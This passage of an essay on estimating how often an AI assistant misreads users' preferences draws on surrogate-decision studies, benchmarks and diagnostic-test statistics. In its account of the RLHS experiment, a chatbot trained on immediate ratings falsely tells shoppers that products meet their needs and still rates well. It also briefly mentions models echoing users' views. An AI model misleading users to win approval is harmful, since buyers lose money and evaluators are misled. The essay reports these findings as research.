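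Stand-ins' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *"I Wish I Knew"* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people over 50 in Switzerland thought their partners wanted at the end of life with the partners' own answers. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who gave exactly the right answer ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" got only about 0.7 more answers right, out of 11, than people who said they knew little.

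### When nearly everyone says yes

A high rate of agreement may be weak evidence that stand-ins know the people they speak for well. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency-department patients in Michigan who had not come in with a stroke, along with the person accompanying each patient. Patients and companions both considered what to do if the patient had a stroke. In one scenario, the choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment.

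| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chooses the drug | 191 | 4 | 195 |
| Companion refuses it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 5 | 200 |

The companions' answers matched the patients' in 192 of 200 cases (96%), but a stranger who always said yes would have matched 195. The companions identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

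Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance if the companions said yes just as often but without regard to which patient they were speaking for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of companions chose the drug. By chance, both would choose it in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs, and both would refuse it in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%. Chance agreement is therefore about 95.1%, and

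kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

Bryant and colleagues think this figure understates how well the companions did, because kappa tends to be low when almost everyone gives the same answer. They prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement here at only about 5% and gives a score of 0.96.

The better measure depends on what we want to know. A hospital that wants to know how often a companion's decision would match the patient's can use the 96% agreement rate. An evaluator checking an assistant needs to know whether stand-ins can identify the users who differ from the majority, because an assistant that gives everyone the popular answer will misread those users. Kappa comes closer to measuring this, although five refusals are too few to estimate it precisely.

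The companions did worse when the choice was less obvious. Forty-three patients would have joined a clinical trial of an experimental treatment, but the companions chose the trial for only nine of them. Agreement was 74% and kappa 0.11. Patients split more evenly over a second trial, which had a more complicated design. Agreement fell to 49% and kappa to −0.02, which is what guessing would produce. The companions still rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10.

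The Swiss couples show the same problem. About 95% of people wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. Partners predicted each other's answers correctly 81% of the time, their highest accuracy on any question, but assuming that everyone would forgo treatment would have been right about 95% of the time.

### The stand-in's own wishes and interests

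Relatives often assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves. This is called projection, and it can look like knowledge of the patient. Suppose that in 70% of couples, both partners would want the same health plan. Husbands who name their own favourite will be right about their wives 70% of the time, slightly more often than the relatives in the medical studies. To find out whether the husbands know anything about their wives' preferences, the evaluator should also ask which plan they want for themselves, and then look only at couples who disagree, because a husband who only projects will always be wrong in those cases.

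The stand-in may also have something to gain. In an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong notes that people who love a patient may keep treatment going even when they know the patient would rather die. An inheritance or large medical bills can lead others to favor stopping treatment. The conflict is milder but more common with health plans, because a husband who shares a bank account with the user also pays her premiums and hospital bills.

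Interests and fears push errors in particular directions, which a single accuracy figure does not show. In the first clinical-trial scenario, 34 of the 52 disagreements involved a companion refusing a trial that the patient wanted. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than patients wanted. The two kinds of error may not be equally serious. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is worse than wrongly offering it, because doctors and relatives can still review a decision to offer it. An evaluator should report the two kinds of error separately.

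Shalowitz and colleagues report that several studies found doctors even less accurate than relatives at predicting what patients want, although doctors have no inheritance at stake and have seen many similar cases. Albert Mulley and colleagues call a doctor's mistaken belief about what a patient wants a "silent misdiagnosis", because it can go unnoticed when a wrong diagnosis of disease often would not. Professional norms are one likely cause. A doctor who considers a treatment standard may assume that patients want it, and an insurance broker who believes that sensible people buy broad cover may interpret whatever a customer says as a sign of caution.

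Using medical records instead of asking professionals is risky. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. Doctors may have misunderstood the other patients or never updated their records. Either way, an evaluator who scored an AI system against those orders would mark many correct inferences wrong.

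### Strangers with a file

Annotators usually know the user only from a record of past behaviour. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested how much they can learn from such a record. Sixteen users each rated 15 films they had seen and wrote a sentence about every one. They then rated new films picked by six recommender systems. Nineteen other people read the earlier ratings and comments and guessed, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the user would like each new film.

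The annotators matched the user's rating exactly 33% of the time and came within one point 78% of the time. When Lu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "like" and "dislike", the annotators were right 62% of the time. Users liked about half of the films, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was roughly 0.24. By that measure, the annotators, who were strangers with a short file, did slightly better than the companions did in the stroke study, although the raw agreement there was much higher, at 96%.

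Using more annotators helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. A majority of three was right 64% of the time, rather than about 68%. The annotators also agreed with each other more often (68%) than with the user (62%), presumably because they drew the same wrong conclusions from the same file. Agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

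The annotators were more useful for comparing systems. Their guesses ranked the six recommender systems in the same order as the users' own ratings did. Individual mistakes matter less here as long as they don't favour one system over another. For example, if annotators assumed that everyone likes famous films, they would overrate a system that recommends only famous films. The study is small, but it suggests that an evaluator could use annotators to decide which of two assistants infers preferences better, even without knowing how often either is wrong.

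Lu and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a recommender system predicted people's film ratings better than human annotators did. Annotators are awkward judges of such a system because they are more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the evaluator asks a relative of each of the 1,000 health-plan users which plan the user would want, and the relatives are right 68% of the time, whether or not the assistant was right. They would contradict the assistant on 136 of the 200 users it misread, but also on 256 of the 800 it read correctly. The relatives would therefore disagree with the assistant on 392 users, or 39%, and would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of them.

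The correction from the retest can undo this:

error rate = (0.392 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 20%.

But dividing by 0.36 nearly triples any mistake in the inputs. If the evaluator assumed the relatives were right 72% of the time, the answer would be about 25%, and at 65% it would be 14%. The evaluator therefore can't safely borrow the 68% from studies of life support, and would have to measure the relatives' accuracy on health plans, using a sample of users who can answer for themselves.

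### AI simulations of individuals

An AI model can stand in for far more people than an annotator can, and can read much longer files. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 all this material except each person's answers to the questions they were testing, and asked it to answer as that person would.

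Here are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
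| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing basic facts about a person barely improved on guessing the most common answer. Simulations built from those facts agreed more often with a generic simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). An evaluator who asks a chatbot what a 34-year-old freelance designer would want from her insurance will probably get a stereotype. When given the interview and the surveys, the simulations agreed more often with the person than with the generic simulation.

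Retest agreement is not an upper limit on how well a simulation can match a person's answers. The person's slips on either occasion can lower retest agreement, while a perfect stand-in would disagree only when the person slipped on the first. In the health-plan retest, users repeated their own answers 74.5% of the time, but someone who knew every user's true preference would have matched 85% of the first answers. Park and colleagues' simulations may therefore have more room to improve than the 6.7-point gap between 72.8% and 79.5% suggests.

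The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. In five games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 when the model had the two-hour interview and the surveys, and 0.27 when it had only the basic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. People were fairly consistent, since their choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, but the interview didn't help the model predict them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is involved.

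Choosing insurance resembles both an opinion survey and a game with money, so we can't use either result to estimate how well a simulation would predict insurance choices. A developer would have to test that directly.

### The dispute over patient preference predictors

Even a crude patient preference predictor can be about as accurate as relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule, based on surveys of the American public, that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and many gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to go by whether the description sounded hopeful. Still, the rule matched relatives who had lived with the patient for years,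 even though it used no information about the individual patient.

Later predictors do use information about the individual. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people that predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, which was better than their partners did. In Meier and colleagues' study, which used data from the same survey, about 63% of people wanted resuscitation, so the models were probably seven or eight percentage points more accurate than predicting yes for everyone.

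Language models have produced similar figures. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 could predict treatment choices about 70% of the time after seeing sample answers. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that it is unclear whether such models can predict how individuals differ. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing the most popular answer would have matched the users' choices.

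The most ambitious proposal is the personalised predictor, or P4, a language model trained on a patient's own emails, posts and records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it faces a dilemma, using the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. If Alice wrote to a friend last month that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine, her family can read the message themselves and see when and to whom she wrote it. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will rely on patterns from the general population, but its answer will appear to reflect Alice's own views.

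Marchegiani thinks the most likely case is that Alice's messages conflict. She may have repeated her church's teaching against withdrawing life support for years and only recently confided her doubts to a friend. A model trained on all of these messages will tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds what the patient wrote for and against a treatment and shows it word for word, with its date and source.

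A month earlier, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had defended the P4 against some similar objections in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They regard the tendency to fall back on general patterns as a technical problem that better training might solve, and say that only building and testing a P4 will show how accurate it is. They add that relatives are often wrong too, that some patients have no relatives, and that the tool would only advise. It could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in a certain state.

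Marchegiani's dilemma seems too simple as an argument about accuracy, because much of the evidence about a person lies between an explicit statement and nothing. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, but gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. Marchegiani would object that such inferences rest on facts about people in general and not on the patient's own values. This objection is serious if the aim is to respect the patient's autonomy, but it doesn't make the inferences less accurate.

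Her search tool's results are clearly easier to check, however. She points out that nobody can reliably trace a trained model's output back to a particular message. Even if a P4 cited an old email, someone would still have to find the email, if it existed, and check that the P4's account of it was accurate.

Both sides have also used an earlier figure of about 85% from Park and colleagues' project. Marchegiani treats it as the share of answers the simulations got right. Earp and colleagues sometimes do too, but elsewhere they correctly describe it as the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. The new result is 92% by that measure, but the simulations still predicted only 72.8% of answers correctly.

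### Scoring guesses against doubtful answers

All these accuracy figures depend on the patients' own answers, which the researchers used to score the stand-ins. Patients had to imagine being in a coma, and the follow-up studies of end-of-life wishes suggest they might have answered differently a few months later. If each patient's answer matched their true preference only 85% of the time, and those errors were unrelated to the relatives' errors, then relatives who agreed with 68% of the answers would have identified the true preference about 76% of the time.

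Shared misunderstandings have the opposite effect. If a husband and wife both believe that resuscitation nearly always works, he may correctly predict that she will say yes to it. The researcher then records a success, although the wife might refuse if she knew the real odds. If she would, both her answer and his prediction are wrong by the informed standard.

Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, not necessarily what the patient would say. Their example is someone who wants to be treated but is so afraid of needles that they would refuse an intravenous drug. A good P4 would recommend the drug, but designers who tested it against the patient's stated choices would count that as an error. They would need to score it against something else, such as what the patient says after discussing the fear with a doctor.

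They concede that nobody can fully validate any method of predicting what an incapacitated patient wants. The patient may have left no record and may never recover, and one who does recover may have changed in the meantime. They propose comparing relatives, P4s and other predictors on the same hypothetical scenarios, and studying people close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers could record these patients' wishes shortly before they lose that ability, ask again if they recover, and see which method came closest using only earlier information. This would show which predictor is best, but not how often it is wrong about patients who never recover.

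### An AI judge that makes the same mistakes

Developers could also have a second AI model read the assistant's conversations and judge what each user wanted. This is cheap, and the judge may be quite accurate on average, but it may misjudge the same users the assistant did. The freelance designer misunderstood the deductible, so she told the assistant that she wanted the lowest premium. A second model that reads the same conversation will probably also conclude that she wanted the lowest premium, and so might a human annotator.

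AI models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the user. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites findings that models playing different people in a debate drift towards their own default views, and that groups of AI agents converge more strongly than groups of humans. It also cites evidence that models trained on human feedback adapt their answers to users' stated views. A judge that can see the assistant's conclusion might also defer to it, so the evaluator should hide that conclusion from the judge.

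Suppose the judge picks the right health plan for 850 of the 1,000 users, which makes it much more accurate than the relatives. Those 850 include 790 of the 800 users whom the assistant read correctly, but only 60 of the 200 whom it misread. The judge then contradicts the assistant about just 70 users, so the assistant's error rate appears to be 7%. The usual correction for a judge that is right 85% of the time gives −11%. An error rate can't be negative, so the evaluator can at least tell that the judge's mistakes are not independent of the assistant's. The relatives were less accurate, but their answers led to the correct estimate of 20% because their mistakes were independent of the assistant's.

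Evidence the assistant never had would help, such as the user's answer to the comprehension question about the deductible. The evaluator should also phone a random sample of the 930 users on whom the two models agree, not only the 70 on whom they disagree. Both models are wrong about 140 of the 930, so 100 calls should find about 15 such users.

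## Testing the measures on preferences known in advance

Phoning users reveals misreadings only if the users' own answers are right, and nobody can check that with real users. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling participants what to want, so that the right answer is known before the assistant responds. We can call a preference assigned this way a planted preference.

In the regret example, we assumed that 40% of the misread users and 10% of the others would report regret. With planted preferences, an evaluator could measure these figures. Suppose 250 participants each get a card telling them to fear large bills or to care only about the premium. Without seeing the card, the assistant talks to each participant, infers a preference and recommends a plan. The evaluator later asks about regret. If the assistant misread 50 participants and 40 of them report regret, regret has a sensitivity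 of 80%. If 20 of the other 200 report regret, its specificity is 90%. The evaluator could score satisfaction ratings or annotators' guesses in the same way.

### A shop with hidden product details

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 200 people in the United States. Each participant had to shop for a product that met an assigned requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could not see the products' features, so they had to rely on a chatbot. In each of two rounds, they could ask it about the feature or the price, or go straight to a decision.

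After buying something or leaving without buying, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while the others were told nothing new. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

The experiment compared two versions of the chatbot, both based on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. During training, a larger AI model played the customer and judged the conversations. It judged one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's after it was given a simulated outcome of the purchase. Each version had 100 users, ten in each of ten shopping scenarios.

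Because the researchers knew the requirement, they could also calculate a "true utility" for each participant. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
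|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that compared them by asking customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility among users of the better chatbot, but not among users of the worse one.

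The likely explanation is that people cannot rate a chatbot lower for a falsehood they have not noticed. In one simulated conversation, the customer needs a television that plays 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback says that all three options do and that the cheapest costs $953, although the product details do not specify whether that one plays 3D films. The customer buys it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback says that this detail is missing and recommends a suitable television for $1,475. The two answers sound equally helpful to someone who cannot see the product details.

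### Scoring the returns

We can also use the results to check how well returns identify bad purchases. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who bought a suitable product bought the cheapest one, so every utility score is 1, 0 or −1. The average score is then the share of people who bought a suitable product minus the share who bought an unsuitable one. The average squared score is the sum of the two shares, and it also equals the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation. Liang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.87 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.60 for the other.

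For the immediate-feedback chatbot, the two shares add up to 0.16² + 0.87² = 0.78. Out of every 100 users, about 47 bought an unsuitable product, 31 bought a suitable one and 22 bought nothing. For the hindsight chatbot, the same calculation gives 6 users who bought an unsuitable product, 49 who bought a suitable one and 45 who bought nothing.

About 60% of the first chatbot's buyers had an unsuitable product, and 64% returned what they bought. With the second chatbot, about 11% had an unsuitable product and 23% returned theirs, so at least one in eight buyers must have returned something that met the requirement. Allowing for buyers who overpaid changes these shares somewhat, but returns still outnumber unsuitable purchases. The buyers who returned suitable products may have suspected that they had paid too much, or they may not have cared. Participants received a flat $1.10 whatever they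 bought, for about five minutes' work, so returning a good television cost them nothing.

### What the buyers learned

The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 partly follows from the study's design, so it is weaker evidence for asking people again once they know the outcome than it first appears. Participants' only task was to find a product that met the requirement, and the experimenters told buyers whether they had succeeded just before the second rating. Someone who was told to buy an 8K television and then learns that the one they bought isn't 8K is unlikely to give the shop a top rating. Whether the product meets the requirement also largely determines the true utility score.

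The difference in true utility does not depend on anyone's ratings, so it avoids this problem and is good evidence that the hindsight chatbot gave better advice. The hindsight ratings are weaker evidence about how well a follow-up survey would work in ordinary life, where nobody tells a health-plan customer that her plan does not match her preferences. She has to work that out from whatever bills she gets, and she may get none.

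Even in the experiment, people learned only part of the truth. Someone who left because the chatbot wrongly said that nothing was suitable would never have found out. Buyers also didn't learn whether they could have paid less. In a simulated conversation about dishwashers, Liang and colleagues show a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommending a suitable model at $950 without mentioning another suitable one at $770. The customer would have learned that the $950 model met the requirement, and so would have had no reason to complain.

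The experiment also did not really test misinference. Participants asked the chatbot about the feature they needed, so it did not have to infer what they wanted. It instead gave them false information about the products, so the results show how well ratings and returns detect a bad purchase. To test how well they detect a misread preference, an experimenter would have to withhold the requirement and make the chatbot infer it.

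### Planting preferences in simulated users

Benchmarks for AI assistants hide the user's preference from the assistant, but most use simulated users, because an AI model can play thousands of them cheaply. The developer writes a preference, has the simulated user reveal it in conversation, and later checks whether the assistant has learned it.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which has 1,000 such preferences. For example, a user mentions disliking jazz, talks about other things for a while, and then asks what to do in New Orleans. An assistant that recommends jazz clubs fails. In some versions the user states the preference outright, and in others the user reveals it by accepting or rejecting options.

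After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models tested followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time, even when the user had stated it outright. But many of these failures were not misinferences. On restaurant questions, adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. The model could evidently find the preference but didn't use it without the reminder. An evaluator who saw only the recommendations would have counted those cases as wrong inferences.

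*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored the inference separately. Its simulated users want different things in different situations, such as classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. They never state the preference directly, but criticise the assistant's drafts until it gets them right. The model under test then reads eight earlier conversations and a new request, and writes down the preference it infers for that request.

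Another AI model splits the planted preference and the inferred preference into small checklist items and compares them, giving half credit for partial matches. About half of what the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inferred was right (49% precision), and it found about two-thirds of what the user wanted (65% recall). When it saw only the relevant conversations, precision rose to 70% and recall to 85%, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing which evidence to use.

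These 2025 scores are out of date because the models behind them are several generations old. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026 on 130 phone tasks for an invented user called Jordan Avery. The models could read a log of 3,051 things Jordan had done and could ask Jordan questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but was right on only 69.4% of the choices that depended on Jordan's wishes. It completed 47.7% of the tasks without error.

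The 69.4% combines two abilities, finding answers in the log and asking Jordan for what the log lacks. Claude Opus 5 was right 76.3% of the time when the log contained the answer, such as Jordan's usual restaurant. Its accuracy fell to 51.3% when only Jordan could know the answer, such as the size of tonight's party, mostly because it didn't ask. Telling a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to clarify the request before starting raised its share of completed tasks from 39% to 54%, but also led it to ask many more unnecessary questions.

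A benchmark can also make a model look better at inferring preferences than it is. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite their multiple-choice questions without the user's conversations. The model still chose the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong answers tend to have it in common, so the right one stands out. On true-or-false questions, the model scored 55% without the conversations, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Readers of benchmark scores should look for this kind of blind test.

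### Will the scores carry over to real users?

Planted preferences are usually clearer than real ones, because developers remove the unclear cases. When Ning and colleagues found weak or mixed evidence for a preference in Jordan's log, they changed the log until it supported a clear answer. In a check by Guo and colleagues, people who read the relevant conversation identified the preference at least 96% of the time. The simulated users in CUPID keep giving feedback until they are fully satisfied, but a real user may give up after one bad draft.

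A benchmark needs right answers for scoring, so this test leaves out people who are undecided or confused. Guo and colleagues describe it as a controlled diagnostic, not a full simulation of real behaviour. But the people it leaves out are probably the ones an assistant is most likely to misread.

Planted preferences also stay fixed. The assistant can't talk a simulated user into liking jazz if the script says otherwise, and a participant told to buy an 8K television won't discover after six months that 4K is fine. This makes the proxy measures look better too, because nobody in the test comes to like the wrong product in either of these ways.

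Suppose the evaluator finds that 80% of misread participants report regret, as in the experiment with the cards, and 10% of the others do. Among the real health-plan users, 20% are misread, and the figures are 40% and 10%, so 16% report regret overall. An evaluator who corrects that 16% with the experimental figures gets an error rate of (16 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 9%, less than half the true rate.

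Simulated users may also judge differently from the people they represent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person. The simulated users reproduced the chatbots' average popularity almost perfectly. But they picked the person's favourite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations, and 40% when they read the person's real ones instead. Guessing would give 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings matched on the favourite 69% of the time. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with human annotators.

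Predicting what real people prefer also remains difficult for models. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, uses human rankings as its ground truth. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 64.6% of the pairwise comparisons right (guessing would get 50%). On average, five of the models ranked the options slightly against the human order.

Some features of these tests make them harder than real use. Benchmark designers often choose unusual preferences so that a model can't succeed by common sense, whereas real users are more predictable. Real preferences can also be stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views, although some may have agreed out of politeness. And people may regret a bad choice less if the preference was only an instruction on a card.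 On balance, though, planted preferences are likely to make both the assistant and the checks look better than they would with real users. Benchmark scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which assistant reads preferences better, but they are a poor guide to how often either misreads its users.

### Making the test harder

An experimenter can narrow this gap by planting preferences that are as awkward as real ones. For the health plans, the cards could include some of these:

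| What the card tells the participant | Correct inference | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| You dread large bills, but mention this only if asked. | Expensive plan | Whether the assistant asks |
| Either plan would suit you. | No clear preference | Overconfidence |
| You want the lowest premium, and you never want to owe a hospital money. | Unresolved until the participant says which matters more | Conflicting wishes |
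| You want to save money. Halfway through, you learn that you are having a baby and now want protection. | Cheap plan at first, expensive plan afterwards | Changing preferences |
| You dread large bills, but you think the deductible applies only to hospital stays. | Expensive plan, by the informed standard | Shared misunderstandings |

For the card with conflicting wishes, the experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as correct. Otherwise the score may only reflect which kind of evidence a model favours. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that when people's written instructions conflicted with their choices, AI agents running on Claude were more likely to follow the instructions than those running on GPT.

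Most models tested in CUPID did better on changing preferences than on stable ones, apparently because they gave the most recent conversations more weight. A model that always favors the latest evidence will pass such a test without detecting any change. The experimenter could identify such models by ending some conversations with an exception, such as a participant asking about the expensive plan on behalf of her mother.

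A test should also include situations where the assistant ought to set aside a known preference. In *PairPref* (2026), a user who likes pour-over coffee has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the reply suggesting the urn coffee when given two prepared replies, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Across eight models, between 71% and 92% of the pairs of written replies used the preference both where it fit and where it did not.

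To test regret and satisfaction, the experimenter should give participants a reason to care about their assigned preference, for instance by paying a bonus that depends on how well the plan fits their card. Participants should then see a year of simulated medical bills and rate the plan without being told whether it was the right one. Some will have a good year on the wrong plan by luck, as some real users do.

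The experimenter should report results separately for each card. Regret might identify 80% of the misread participants who know they dread large bills and understand both plans, but only 20% of those who misunderstand the deductible. To apply these figures to real customers, the evaluator would also need to know how many customers misunderstand the deductible, which a comprehension question can help estimate.

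## Estimating an error rate from several imperfect measures

An experimenter who plants preferences can measure how often a check catches a misreading, but the figures may not hold for real customers. It would be better to estimate each check's sensitivity and specificity from real customers, without knowing which of them the assistant misread. Medical researchers face the same problem with diseases that have no perfect test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how they deal with it.

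An evaluator can combine several tests by a fixed rule into a composite reference standard. Suppose the follow-up letter produces a mismatch with the assistant's inference for 290 of the 1,000 health-plan users, 160 users report regret, and 80 are in both groups. If the evaluator counts a user as misread when either measure flags her, the estimated error rate is 37%. If both measures have to flag her, it is 8%. The true rate is 20%, but an evaluator who has only these counts has no reason to prefer either rule.

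Another approach, discrepancy analysis, gives an extra test only to people whose first two results disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that researchers usually advise against it because its estimates are biased. It never rechecks people for whom both tests gave the same wrong result. Similarly, an evaluator who phones only the users whose answers contradict the assistant's inference will miss cases where the two agree but are wrong.

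Latent class analysis does not need such a rule. It assumes that each user belongs to one of two hidden classes, here the users the system misread and those it read correctly. It then searches for the class sizes and the accuracy of each measure that would together produce the observed counts. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* applies this method to mental health, which is probably the closest medical parallel to preferences.

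### Two measures and two groups

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers give them to two groups with different rates of the disease. The paper's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. From the test results alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture and found that the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%, close to Hui and Walter's estimates.

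For the health plans, the company could create two groups by randomly assigning 1,000 users to the current version of the assistant and another 1,000 to an older version that cannot see spending records. Suppose the current version misreads 20% of its users and the older one 40%. As before, the follow-up letter has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, while regret has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The evaluator knows only the counts and not these percentages.

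| | Current version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch and regret | 80 | 145 |
| Mismatch only | 210 | 285 |
| Regret only | 80 | 75 |
| Neither | 630 | 495 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For example, the letter shows a mismatch for 85% of the 200 users whom the current version misread, and 40% of those also report regret, which gives 68 users. Of the 800 it read correctly, 15% have a mismatch and 10% of those report regret, which gives 12. The sum is the 80 users in the table.

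The six unknowns are the two error rates and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. Each column adds up to 1,000, so only three of its four counts are independent. The two columns therefore supply six independent counts, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns only under some assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the two measures make independent errors given the truth. Among misread users, those the letter misses must be as likely to report regret as those it catches. Among users the assistant read correctly, the letter's result must also be unrelated to reported regret. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Each measure must be equally accurate in both groups, and at least one must be better than chance. The assistant's error rate must also differ between the groups. *Sensitivity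 and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite in African livestock, was designed to compare live animals with those at abattoirs, but infection was about equally common in both. The researchers had to merge the groups and rely partly on outside information about the tests.

### Solving for the error rates

If the system had inferred the preferences of everyone in a group correctly, or of everyone wrongly, mismatch and regret would occur together only by chance. For the current version, 29% of users have a mismatch and 16% report regret, so chance would produce both in 4.64% of users (0.29 × 0.16). In fact, 8% have both, an excess of 3.36 percentage points. For the older version, chance would produce both in 9.46% of users, but 14.5% have both, an excess of 5.04 points.

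The excess arises because misread users are more likely to have a mismatch and also more likely to report regret. If *m* is the share of users the assistant misread,

excess = *m*(1 − *m*) × *A* × *B*,

where *A* is how much more often the letter flags misread users than other users, and *B* is the same figure for regret. In truth *A* is 0.70 (85% minus 15%) and *B* is 0.30 (40% minus 10%), but the evaluator has to work them out.

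The comparison between versions makes this possible. Mismatches are 14 points more common with the older version, and regret is 6 points more common. Since only the error rate differs, a difference of *d* between the two error rates must satisfy *d* × *A* = 0.14 and *d* × *B* = 0.06. Multiplying these gives *d*² × *A* × *B* = 0.0084. Dividing each excess by 0.0084 removes *A* and *B*:

current version: *m*(1 − *m*) / *d*² = 0.0336 / 0.0084 = 4

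older version: *m*(1 − *m*) / *d*² = 0.0504 / 0.0084 = 6.

Error rates of 20% and 40% satisfy both equations, since 0.16 / 0.04 = 4 and 0.24 / 0.04 = 6. The difference *d* is then 0.2, so *A* is 0.70 and *B* is 0.30, and the sensitivities and specificities follow.

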